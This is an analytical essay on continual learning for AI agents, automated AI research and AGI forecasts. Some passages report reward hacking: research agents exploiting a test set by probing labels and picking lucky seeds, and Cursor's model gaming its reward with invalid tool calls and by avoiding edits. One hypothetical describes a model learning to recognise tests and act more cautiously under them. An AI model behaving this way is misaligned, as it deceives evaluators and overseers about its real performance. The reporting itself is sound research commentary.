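In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, proposing ideas, training small models to test them and analysing the results. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 on the same dataset within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000.

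This is impressive, but the comparison makes the agents look better than they are. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more time. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set partly served as practice material. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and used the score to work out the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

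The agents' ideas also didn't always work elsewhere. The best one carried over to mathematics and coding, but another worked only for mathematics. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top ideas, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they hadn't found the right way to apply the idea.

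The experiment is still good evidence that agents can build up knowledge over hundreds of hours without changing their weights. Each agent could read what the others had found and download their code. In preliminary tests, copying all the findings into each agent's own environment worked best. Agents with only a search tool tended to use simple keywords, while those with local copies could browse and come across findings they wouldn't have known to look for. Wen and colleagues don't report a version without sharing, so it isn't clear how much the memory contributed.

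Nine agents that each started with a different broad research direction from a human improved faster and ended with a higher score than nine that chose their own directions. The second group soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own labels. Access to a shared record evidently didn't make the agents explore widely.

Wen and colleagues suggest that research may need a variety of ideas more than good taste in choosing them. This is plausible when an experiment takes two hours and is scored automatically, because a team can try many mediocre ideas and keep the one that works. It is less plausible when each idea takes months to test.

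In a narrower test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that these results aren't speed-ups of real training.

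In this test the model writes code, times it and tries again, so it can learn from its measurements within the session. Neither Opus 4 nor Mythos Preview had to remember an earlier attempt at a real job, so the large improvement between them came from building better models. This seems to have been enough to surpass skilled people on well-defined optimisation problems.

### Research that experts have to judge

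Agents did worse when they had to satisfy experts instead of an automatic test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

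Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and researchers may prefer their own way of answering a question they have worked on for months. But the agents completed the engineering, so they probably didn't fail mainly because they couldn't write or run the code. The rejections alone don't show whether the agents chose the wrong experiments, misread the results or lacked background knowledge that the researchers had acquired over years.

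In Anthropic's test of research judgement, Mythos Preview did well at moments when the researcher had gone off course. Anthropic also checked 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions were better than that move only about 20% of the time.

The models had the record of the session up to that point, but lacked whatever the researcher knew from earlier projects, unless it was in that record. The check may also have favoured the researcher, because the Claude model that acted as judge could see that the researcher's good choice had worked, but not what would have happened after a different one.

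### How much the companies have automated

Companies' records of their own work cover a wider range of tasks than these experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that such data is necessary because capability benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI actually takes over.

Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

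Anthropic based these figures on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal documents, so they are approximate, but the increase is too large to dismiss easily. Anthropic released several better models over the same period, so retraining is a more obvious explanation than learning on the job. Leading a quarter of the work in this sense doesn't mean that Claude could do a quarter of it alone, because the supervisor can choose a suitable task, remind Claude of something it has forgotten and stop it from pursuing a bad idea.

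OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026), it defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). An intervention might supply a fact the agent had lost, correct a poor decision or give permission to continue. Only the first is clearly a memory problem, and the figure doesn't separate the three.

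### Whether AI has made progress faster

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the broadest evidence. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

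Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

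METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It thinks AI assistance probably causes most of the current acceleration, though other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR tentatively puts AI's share at 80%. If the pace doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI assistance alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

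This fits fairly well with Anthropic's more cautious statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) notes that the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. It was therefore possible, but not established, that AI alone had produced a sustained doubling of research speed by the autumn.

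Staff surveys report much larger gains, but they are poor evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at around 12 times on average. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Even if the answers were accurate, overall progress might only have doubled.

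The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that the increase is still informative. If each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work originally took half of the engineers' time, faster coding could at most double their output. An eightfold increase means that the other work also became faster or that the new code needed less of it. The new code could need less other work if engineers were quickly testing many product ideas, which might not improve AI much.

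We can't conclude from METR's assessment that frozen models alone produced a doubling, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap. Nothing suggests that some of the gain came from a new way to train models on their experience at work, but if it did, the public version might omit it.

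Anthropic told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon grow. McCandlish cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR saw no strong evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how much each gain in capability speeds up research suggests a weaker feedback loop, one that couldn't keep progress accelerating by itself. The two findings can both be right, because Cunningham and colleagues asked what would happen without more staff or computing power, whereas Anthropic's computing power kept growing while METR measured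 its progress. The acceleration could also be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, especially since METR's measurements cover well-specified tasks, where they expect AI to help most.

### What still limits the agents

Better memory would remove some of the remaining limits but not others, depending on what causes them. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that an agent can perform much worse when it loses its earlier reasoning, even with the same weights. Comparable cases in real research are harder to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent's memory was an advantage. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic attributes this partly to how hard people find it to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind.

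Poor judgement seems to be the more important limit in open-ended research. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Judgement and memory are hard to separate, though, since an agent that doesn't know which similar approaches failed in previous years would seem to lack judgement. Anthropic allows that scaling up current training methods might never produce great research judgement, in which case it would take a new idea, possibly a new architecture.

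METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the same tasks, which helps to show where it was unreliable. The model had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In the mixed cases it could do the task but not consistently, so more consistent behaviour would help even without better memory.

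On tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, it must have lacked some necessary knowledge or skill. A person who failed five times might work out what was wrong and succeed on the sixth attempt. METR's agents can't do this because each run starts afresh. Giving an agent the full records of its failures before another attempt would be a simple test of whether memory was the problem. If it still failed, training the model on those attempts would show whether changing its weights helped more.

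The agents' cheating in the weak-to-strong experiment is a different kind of failure. They understood the scoring system well enough to exploit it, and a better memory might have helped them cheat more effectively. The remedy, as Wen and colleagues recommend, is to test ideas on data the agents have never been able to query.

Computing power can limit research even if the agents make no mistakes. Anthropic argues that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run at once and how soon it gets the results. A good memory could save some computing power by preventing an agent from repeating a failed experiment, but it wouldn't shorten a training run. METR didn't find that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent further progress within a year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

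Human attention was already scarce by the summer of 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour of human work. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Without that waiting, a session could finish in a fifth of the time. The company would gain less than this, since people often leave one agent idle while they work with another.

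Lasting memory could reduce some of this waiting, because an agent that remembered a reviewer's past objections might ask fewer questions and need fewer corrections. But people also review work because they don't yet trust it, and an agent that remembers more isn't necessarily more trustworthy. A company could remove the delay without improving the agent by approving work automatically, but it would risk missing serious mistakes.

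A stall caused by missing memory would be fairly distinctive. New models would keep improving at self-contained tasks but stop getting better at projects that last for months, even with enough computing power and timely review of their work. Better notes or weight updates would restore progress. METR's time horizons don't test for this, because the models carry nothing over from one task to the next. Anthropic's figure of 26% combines many kinds of research work, so it couldn't show this pattern either.

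## Whether limited continual learning could raise capabilities unpredictably

If a lack of memory does hold agents back, even a partial remedy might help them a great deal. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, raised this possibility in a comment on Samuel Knoche's essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* Much thinking about AI safety and the pace of progress assumes that models don't learn after release. Herd pointed out that nobody knows how much continual learning it would take, or how good it would have to be, to undermine that thinking.

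### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused ability that a fairly small change could release. Knoche argues that language models have one because they already have two superhuman memories. Their weights hold more facts and skills than anyone could acquire in several lifetimes, and a context window of 128,000 tokens holds the equivalent of a 300-page book. But the models don't store what is in the window in their weights. He compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. If continual learning is a key bottleneck, he thinks solving it could produce a "step change" in general capability.

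Knoche's main evidence that a solution may be close comes from two designs by Google researchers, Titans and the later Nested Learning. Titans adds a memory module that changes its own weights in response to surprising input. The largest Titans experiment used a model with 760 million parameters, and Knoche had found no larger test, so Titans is weak evidence about leading models.

A commenter on the essay gave a different reason to expect surprises. Developers train models on books, documents and other finished text, which rarely shows someone failing, getting feedback and learning from it. The commenter suggested that Titans might already be able to learn crudely on the job, but that nobody would know because nobody has trained it on suitable data. If this speculation is right, a new dataset could be enough to produce the ability, and there would be no new design for people to notice beforehand.

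Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, expected the effects of memory to range from minor to opening up new areas of capability, especially in long tasks. With memory, an agent that has worked out something important shouldn't have to repeat the reasoning, or risk failing to work it out the next time. He thought that memory systems were already good enough for limited use, and that the main obstacle was that agents weren't competent enough to direct their own learning. If so, a memory tool that barely helps one model might be much more useful to a more competent successor.

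Within days of Herd's essay, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's other conversations, which became a large informal test of limited memory. Gwern, commenting on the essay, said the feature would show how much simple personalization could help. Some weeks later he hadn't noticed any clear big benefits, and concluded that it mostly retrieved snippets and summaries. This counts against the idea that any memory at all would transform a model. But most chats are short, so memory can help less with them than with a long project.

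### Fewer repeated mistakes

A small gain in reliability can make a large difference to the length of task an agent can finish. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, any mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent of one another. The agent then completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ, which equals one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

For an agent that is 99% reliable at each step, this gives about 69 steps. The table shows what happens if memory prevents some of that agent's mistakes.

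| Mistakes prevented | Success per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 69 |
| 25% | 99.25% | 92 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 138 |
| 75% | 99.75% | 277 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 693 |

Preventing the first 75% of mistakes adds 208 steps to the length of task an agent can handle, and preventing the next 15% adds another 416. Short tests would hardly reveal the difference. An agent that is 99.5% reliable at each step would complete a 100-step task without a mistake 61% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable would do so 90% of the time, but the second agent could handle tasks five times as long with the same success rate.

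But memory can only prevent mistakes that resemble earlier ones. If half of an agent's mistakes are new, even a perfect memory of the others only doubles the number of steps. It isn't clear what share of mistakes are new in real jobs. An agent can also make mistakes by applying its notes in the wrong place. If the notes prevent one mistake in every 200 steps but cause another, the agent is back at 69 steps.

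Real agents can also recover from many mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a share *c* of them, only the rest are fatal, and the formula becomes

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, the same as an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and never repairs any mistakes. Memory could therefore help by teaching an agent to recognize its typical mistakes, even if it keeps making them. But if memory mainly prevents mistakes that the agent would have repaired anyway, it saves time without making longer tasks possible.

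As *c* approaches 100%, the number of steps grows without limit. Herd described people in roughly this way, saying that they do worse on longer tasks but that a normal adult can keep working on a task of any length and keep getting better at it. He thought it unwise to rule out that AI time horizons would at some point "jump to infinity", leaving only the difficulty of the subtasks as a limit.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because one misunderstanding can cause many mistakes. If the online shop's agent believed that all prices were in dollars, it would get every electronics order wrong, and a single note would fix them all. An agent that made the same number of mistakes, each for a different reason, would need a separate lesson for each. The agents' average reliability doesn't show which would gain more from memory.

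### Skills that build on one another

An agent that made fewer mistakes could do longer tasks made of familiar steps, but to do new kinds of work, it would have to learn skills that make further skills easier to learn. Like Byrnes, Knoche suspects that forming new concepts requires updating a model's weights. If each new concept made it possible to learn others, progress might be slow at first and then speed up.

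Agents don't yet show clear signs that limited continual learning raises their capabilities unpredictably. In *Continual Learning Exam*, where the later levels of each task build on experience from the earlier ones, the best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would get nearly the same results, passing about 46% of the levels and completing 24% of the tasks. The later levels may be harder, which could hide an improvement, but these two figures don't suggest that the benefits of experience were compounding.

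An experiment with Nested Learning tested whether a model can learn new things without losing old ones, which is a precondition for compounding. According to Knoche, the researchers converted an existing Llama 3 model so that some parts updated quickly and others slowly, then had it learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little available text, one after the other. A standard model learning from context lost much of its ability in the first language once the second was introduced. With three levels of memory, the converted model did almost as well as if it had learned only one. This is encouraging for retention, but it isn't evidence that skills built on one another, because knowing Manchu does little to help anyone learn Kalamang.

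### Lessons pooled across many copies

Patel (2025) predicted in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that there would be "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once continual learning is solved. Unlike people, copies of a model could merge what they have learned, so an AI with copies in every kind of job would in effect be learning every job. Patel thought such an AI might fairly quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, without further progress in algorithms.

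Pooling what copies of a model learn is especially valuable for rare events. Suppose an engineer has about a 1% chance each year of seeing a certain fault in a power station. Most engineers will never see it. If 100 copies of a model each do a year of the same work, the chance that at least one of them sees the fault is 63%, and with 1,000 copies it is over 99.9%. Once one copy has dealt with the fault, every copy could know what to do.

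The benefit shrinks as copies are added. By the same arithmetic, another 1,000 copies would add almost nothing about this fault and would help only with even rarer ones. Patel argued similarly in December 2025 that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work and the next thousand less. He doubted that the millionth would see something important that the other 999,999 had missed.

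The argument that pooled experience would lead to superintelligence is weaker. An AI that knew every existing job might find connections between fields that no specialist could, but its experience wouldn't necessarily help it with problems that no worker has solved. Developers would also need a way to combine the lessons without damaging the model. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested a still hypothetical approach to Patel, in which specialised agents would do different jobs and then return what they had learned to a "hive mind" model, which would train on all of it in batches.

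Cursor's coding model, which learns from its users' responses, is the closest thing to limited continual learning in commercial use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in trials comparing versions on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't say how many updates produced them. The gains are useful but nothing like a sudden jump in capability. A method that also carried over specific lessons from each project might produce larger gains.

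At Cursor, training originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this second change through monitoring and corrected the reward. Otherwise, the amount of editing would have dropped sharply. These cases show that learning from deployment can change a system in ways its developer didn't intend, although neither made the system more capable.

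### Systems that improve their own learning

An agent could also use experience to get better at learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes two connected loops. The inner loop updates the agent's memory as it works, and the outer loop changes how the agent manages that memory, based on how well its tasks go. For example, an agent might discover that its notes are more helpful when they include the reason for each decision. It would then learn more from its next project, possibly including another way to improve its notes.

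The total gain from repeated improvements is difficult to predict. Suppose the first improvement is worth one point and each later one is worth *k* times the one before. If *k* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k), which is 5 points for *k* = 0.8 and 20 points for *k* = 0.95. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. After five rounds, a system with *k* = 0.95 has gained 4.5 points and one with *k* = 1.05 has gained 5.5. With noisy measurements, a developer could easily fail to tell them apart, even though the first is already about a quarter of the way to its limit and the second has no limit. In reality, *k* would change from round to round, which makes extrapolation even less reliable.

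Cunningham and colleagues' estimates suggest that AI research as a whole is still below a threshold of this kind, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for agents that improve their own memory. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers could discover how to learn as people do while lacking "the basic learning capabilities that children have". This is a reasonable objection to predictions of a sudden breakthrough and to the order of events Kokotajlo expects. It is less persuasive against the possibility of a series of small improvements to notes and training, since none requires the agent to solve the whole problem.

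### Why progress might be gradual

Patel expects a complete solution to be enormously valuable, but he doesn't expect it to arrive all at once. He compares continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 and which developers have kept improving since. In December 2025 he thought that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He didn't expect the first company to gain a runaway lead, because competitors would work out how each early version worked and copy it.

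*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* also treats continual learning as a matter of degree. It describes current models as very weak continual learners, but says that major advances in AI may not need a breakthrough in this area.

Gradual progress can still be hard to forecast. Knoche compares continual learning to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which many people credit with shortening the doubling time of METR's time horizons from about seven months to four or five. Suppose continual learning caused a similar change, from seven months to four. No single month would look like a jump, but time horizons would be 2.4 times as long after a year as they would have been under the old trend, and about 6 times as long after two years.

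How much early versions of continual learning matter may depend on the kind of learning they provide. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, thinks the first stage of training gives a model broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep, creative ability in the particular skills developers choose to train. Continual learning might only help an agent adapt at the shallow level, for example by learning a firm's products and procedures. Nesov thinks this could be worth a great deal of money and displace many workers without making AI much more dangerous. To gain deep new skills without people choosing each one in advance, the agent might have to set itself practice problems and train on them.

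He doesn't think shallow continual learning alone would bring AGI forward to 2026–2028, but he thinks it might develop into the deep kind through gradual improvements. One reader objected that continual learning would matter a lot anyway because it would let AI do much longer tasks.

Going by the error calculation, each of them would be right about a different kind of task. If a long task consists of steps that the agent can usually do, as a month of bookkeeping mostly does, shallow adaptation could let the agent complete much longer tasks by removing mistakes about local details. But if even one step needs an idea or skill that the agent lacks, which is more likely when the task is to find a new way to train language models, the agent will fail however reliable it is at the other steps.

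Noisy feedback is another reason to expect slow progress. A company needs roughly 40,000 edits from each version to detect reliably that an update has raised the share of edits users accept from 50% to 51%. Cursor can collect that many, but Jackson and colleagues say it still needs large batches to see progress. An agent in a single firm would take years to collect that many, so it would have to rely on clearer signals, such as a colleague's explanation of what went wrong. As agents do longer tasks, feedback may become clearer because users will judge a finished result, but it will also become less frequent.

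### Gains measured over repeated deployment

Experiments could settle some of this, but few test whether an agent accumulates knowledge from one task to the next. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) finds that most benchmarks still give an agent one short task in a small, closed setting. The studies that do test this, such as Continual Learning Bench, mostly use tens of related problems, and none of those described so far followed an agent through months of a real job.

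The length of a trial matters because early results may not continue. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, reports an experiment in which a language model repeatedly condensed an agent's memories into text. The memory helped at first, but after more rounds of condensing, the agent performed worse than one with no memory. The harm depended on how much the system had written, not on any single bad note. A forecast based on only the early rounds would have wrongly predicted that the memory would keep helping.

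Two recent studies try to measure other things that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) follows a coding agent that revises written skills as it works, and tracks how each update affects other kinds of task as well as the current one. For example, a rule for repairing errors at the edge of a range might end up in the instructions for a sorting task, where it doesn't belong. *Learning on the Job* (2026) examines whether an agent with fixed weights can learn from the feedback that ordinary use already produces, without any other feedback. It also runs each task repeatedly, because earlier work usually reported the success rate from single attempts. This makes it more relevant to the error calculation, which depends on how consistently an agent succeeds.

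So far, the measured gains from limited continual learning are modest, and some methods make performance worse. This is evidence against a large capability overhang that any simple form of memory could unlock. It is weaker evidence about what better methods could do, and almost no evidence about what happens after a year of use.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers and government institutes normally test a model before its release, on the assumption that users will get the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a system that learns in use breaks this assumption, because the results apply only to the version the evaluators tested. If an evaluation takes two weeks and the developer updates the weights every five hours, the model could be 67 versions further on by the time the results are ready.

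The Initiative gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. It learns more about breaking into computer systems from conversations with legitimate security researchers. It also gradually refuses less, because users who object to its refusals often have good reasons. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a test and behave more cautiously when it sees one. In January 2026 the Initiative thought that continual learning at scale was still some way off for leading models. But Cursor's model did learn unintended behaviour from the rewards it received in use, which makes the general mechanism more believable.

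Many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single base model that doesn't change, as the researcher Stephanie Chan has noted in talks including *What happens after we solve continual learning?* and, at a 2026 conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. Developers usually finish a model's safety training shortly before release, so no later training undoes it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a "last-mover advantage" and argues that continual learning would remove it. For example, leaving dangerous information about biology out of the training data works less well if the model can study that information after release and remember it.

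Herd argues that even the memory systems available in 2025 could change how an agent with fixed weights applies its values, if the agent used them to direct its own learning. For example, an agent might conclude that some AI systems count as people and save that conclusion. It would then apply its instruction to avoid harming people to those systems too, although neither the instruction nor the weights had changed. This too is a hypothetical scenario, but Herd suggests testing it now by giving simple agents a memory in a text-based virtual world and observing which beliefs they form.

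Testing an agent with an empty memory would not reveal such effects. Evaluators could fill its memory with artificial notes, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that these probably wouldn't reproduce the chains of events that build up over months of real work. The argument applies most strongly to unlimited weight updates that people can't interpret. When an agent learns by writing notes, people or other models can read and delete them.

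The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several possible responses, including logs of what a system has learned and limits on how far it can change from the tested version before it needs retesting, but considers none of them fully developed. Retesting also has a weakness, because a system that learns from all of its interactions will learn from the tests too. Developers could avoid this by testing a saved copy and then discarding it, though the original would keep changing in the meantime.

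## How forecasters treat continual learning

Most forecasts of AGI depend on some view about continual learning, even if the forecaster never mentions it. Forecasters have to estimate when continual learning will arrive if they think AGI is impossible without it, or how much it helps if they think it is only useful, and one formula covers both cases.

### How it enters a forecast of AGI

Let T be a date, such as the end of 2030, and let CL mean that an effective continual learner exists by then. The probability of AGI by that date is

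P(AGI by T) = P(CL by T) × P(AGI by T | CL by T) + P(no CL by T) × P(AGI by T | no CL by T)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on continual learning by T, 50% on AGI if continual learning arrives by then and 25% on AGI if it doesn't. The forecast for AGI is then (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, or 40%. If continual learning is strictly necessary for AGI, the 25% becomes zero and the forecast falls to 30%.

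Ten points is a small difference for such a disputed question. Necessity matters more for how the forecaster should react to news. If a promising result raises the chance of continual learning from 60% to 80%, the forecast for AGI rises from 40% to 45% in the first case, but from 30% to 40% if continual learning is necessary. If it is strictly necessary, AGI by any date also can't be more likely than continual learning by that date.

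The three inputs aren't independent, because faster AI research could bring both continual learning and AGI sooner. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that research speeds up a lot before T:

| | Chance of CL by T | Chance of AGI by T, with or without CL |
|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up | 90% | 60% |
| Research doesn't speed up | 30% | 20% |

Out of 100 possible futures, 60 have continual learning, and 45 of those also have fast research. AGI arrives in 27 of the 45 and in 3 of the other 15, or 50% of the 60. Of the 40 futures without continual learning, 5 have fast research. AGI arrives in 3 of those 5 and in 7 of the other 35, or 25% of the 40. These are the same inputs as in the first example, and the forecast is again 40%. But here continual learning makes no difference to AGI, which arrives in 60% of the futures with fast research and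 20% of the others, with or without continual learning. The 50% and 25% differ only because continual learning is more common in the futures with fast research.

So a forecaster can believe that AGI is twice as likely with continual learning as without it and still think continual learning contributes nothing to AGI. It is also risky to multiply one person's probability of continual learning by another person's probability of AGI given continual learning, because the second person may be imagining a world in which fast research produced both.

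### What people have predicted, and when

Several people have predicted when continual learning itself will arrive, including Patel, Kokotajlo, Karpathy, Mowshowitz and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is supposed to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
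| Karpathy | October 2025 | Developers fix the main gaps in agents, including continual learning | About a decade |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Another 5 to 10 years |
| Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | Probably in 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context solve it well enough | Clear "within the year" |

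Patel sets a high standard in his June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. In any white-collar job, the AI must learn "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". His example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. The standard doesn't require changes to the model's weights, so a system that learned this well using only notes would meet it.

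His forecast has a median of 2032 but also a long tail of later dates. He thinks that training compute, which has grown more than fourfold a year, can't keep growing at that rate beyond this decade, so the chance of AGI in any given year should fall after 2030. If AGI arrives later than forecast, he thinks the world could still look fairly normal in the 2040s.

Patel doesn't seem to have changed his mind much since. In December 2025, he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" and gave a range of 5 to 10 years, or late 2030 to late 2035, which fits a median of 2032. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, dated 7 August 2026, he still treated continual learning as something AI lacked and would need in order to do whole jobs competently, but he gave no new date.

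Kokotajlo was answering Patel's question, so their dates are comparable. He thought this was their only serious disagreement. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. Kokotajlo considered that roughly equivalent to a superhuman coder, which he expected in early 2028. Their dates for this task were therefore within about a year of each other. Their dates for human-like learning were several years apart because Kokotajlo expected automated research to speed up everything that came after the superhuman coder.

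In his reply, Greenblatt also had a median of roughly 2032, but for "things going crazy" in general, which he didn't think had to wait for AI to learn as efficiently as the best people. If continual learning turned out to be delayed until 2040, Patel should push his AGI forecast back a long way, and Greenblatt should change his much less.

*AI 2027* describes one possible path and doesn't give it a probability. In the scenario, leading models at the start of 2026 can finish programming assignments that take hours but are still bad at long tasks in general. By early 2027, the leading company has begun updating its model's weights every day, and by late 2027 people talk about the many copies of its model Agent-4 as one collective.

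By June 2025, Kokotajlo already expected slower progress than the scenario describes, having moved his median for the intelligence explosion a year later, to 2028. The scenario's schedule for weight updates still doesn't look absurd, since Cursor has updated its coding model even more often. But the scenario's model is a much more capable and general system than Cursor's.

Some forecasts of AGI imply a date for continual learning without stating one. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in an October 2026 interview that he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He had said five to ten years in December 2025, and in April 2026 he named continuous learning as one of the problems researchers still had to solve. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*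 reports that he considers solving these problems essential for AGI. If so, he must think continual learning is at least as likely as AGI by 2029, which would put his date close to Kokotajlo's and well before Patel's. However, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Douglas's prediction has the earliest deadline of these. Transformer reported it as an explicit prediction for 2026 but left out Douglas's "probably". He didn't set a test for "satisfying", so whether the prediction comes true depends on how one defines "solved".

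Douglas was partly right if "solving" continual learning means that agents make good use of earlier work. By February 2026, Ball was seeing Claude apply lessons from old projects to new ones. But in most of the controlled comparisons, the memory systems available in 2026 helped only modestly, and some made results worse, so "solved" would be too strong a word.

If "solved" means that a leading general model automatically updates its weights from users' sessions, the prediction looks wrong, because no leading company seems to have released such a model by December 2026. Cursor comes closest, but its Composer model is specialised for coding. If "solved" means that AI can learn any white-collar job as a person does, nobody has come close to showing this.

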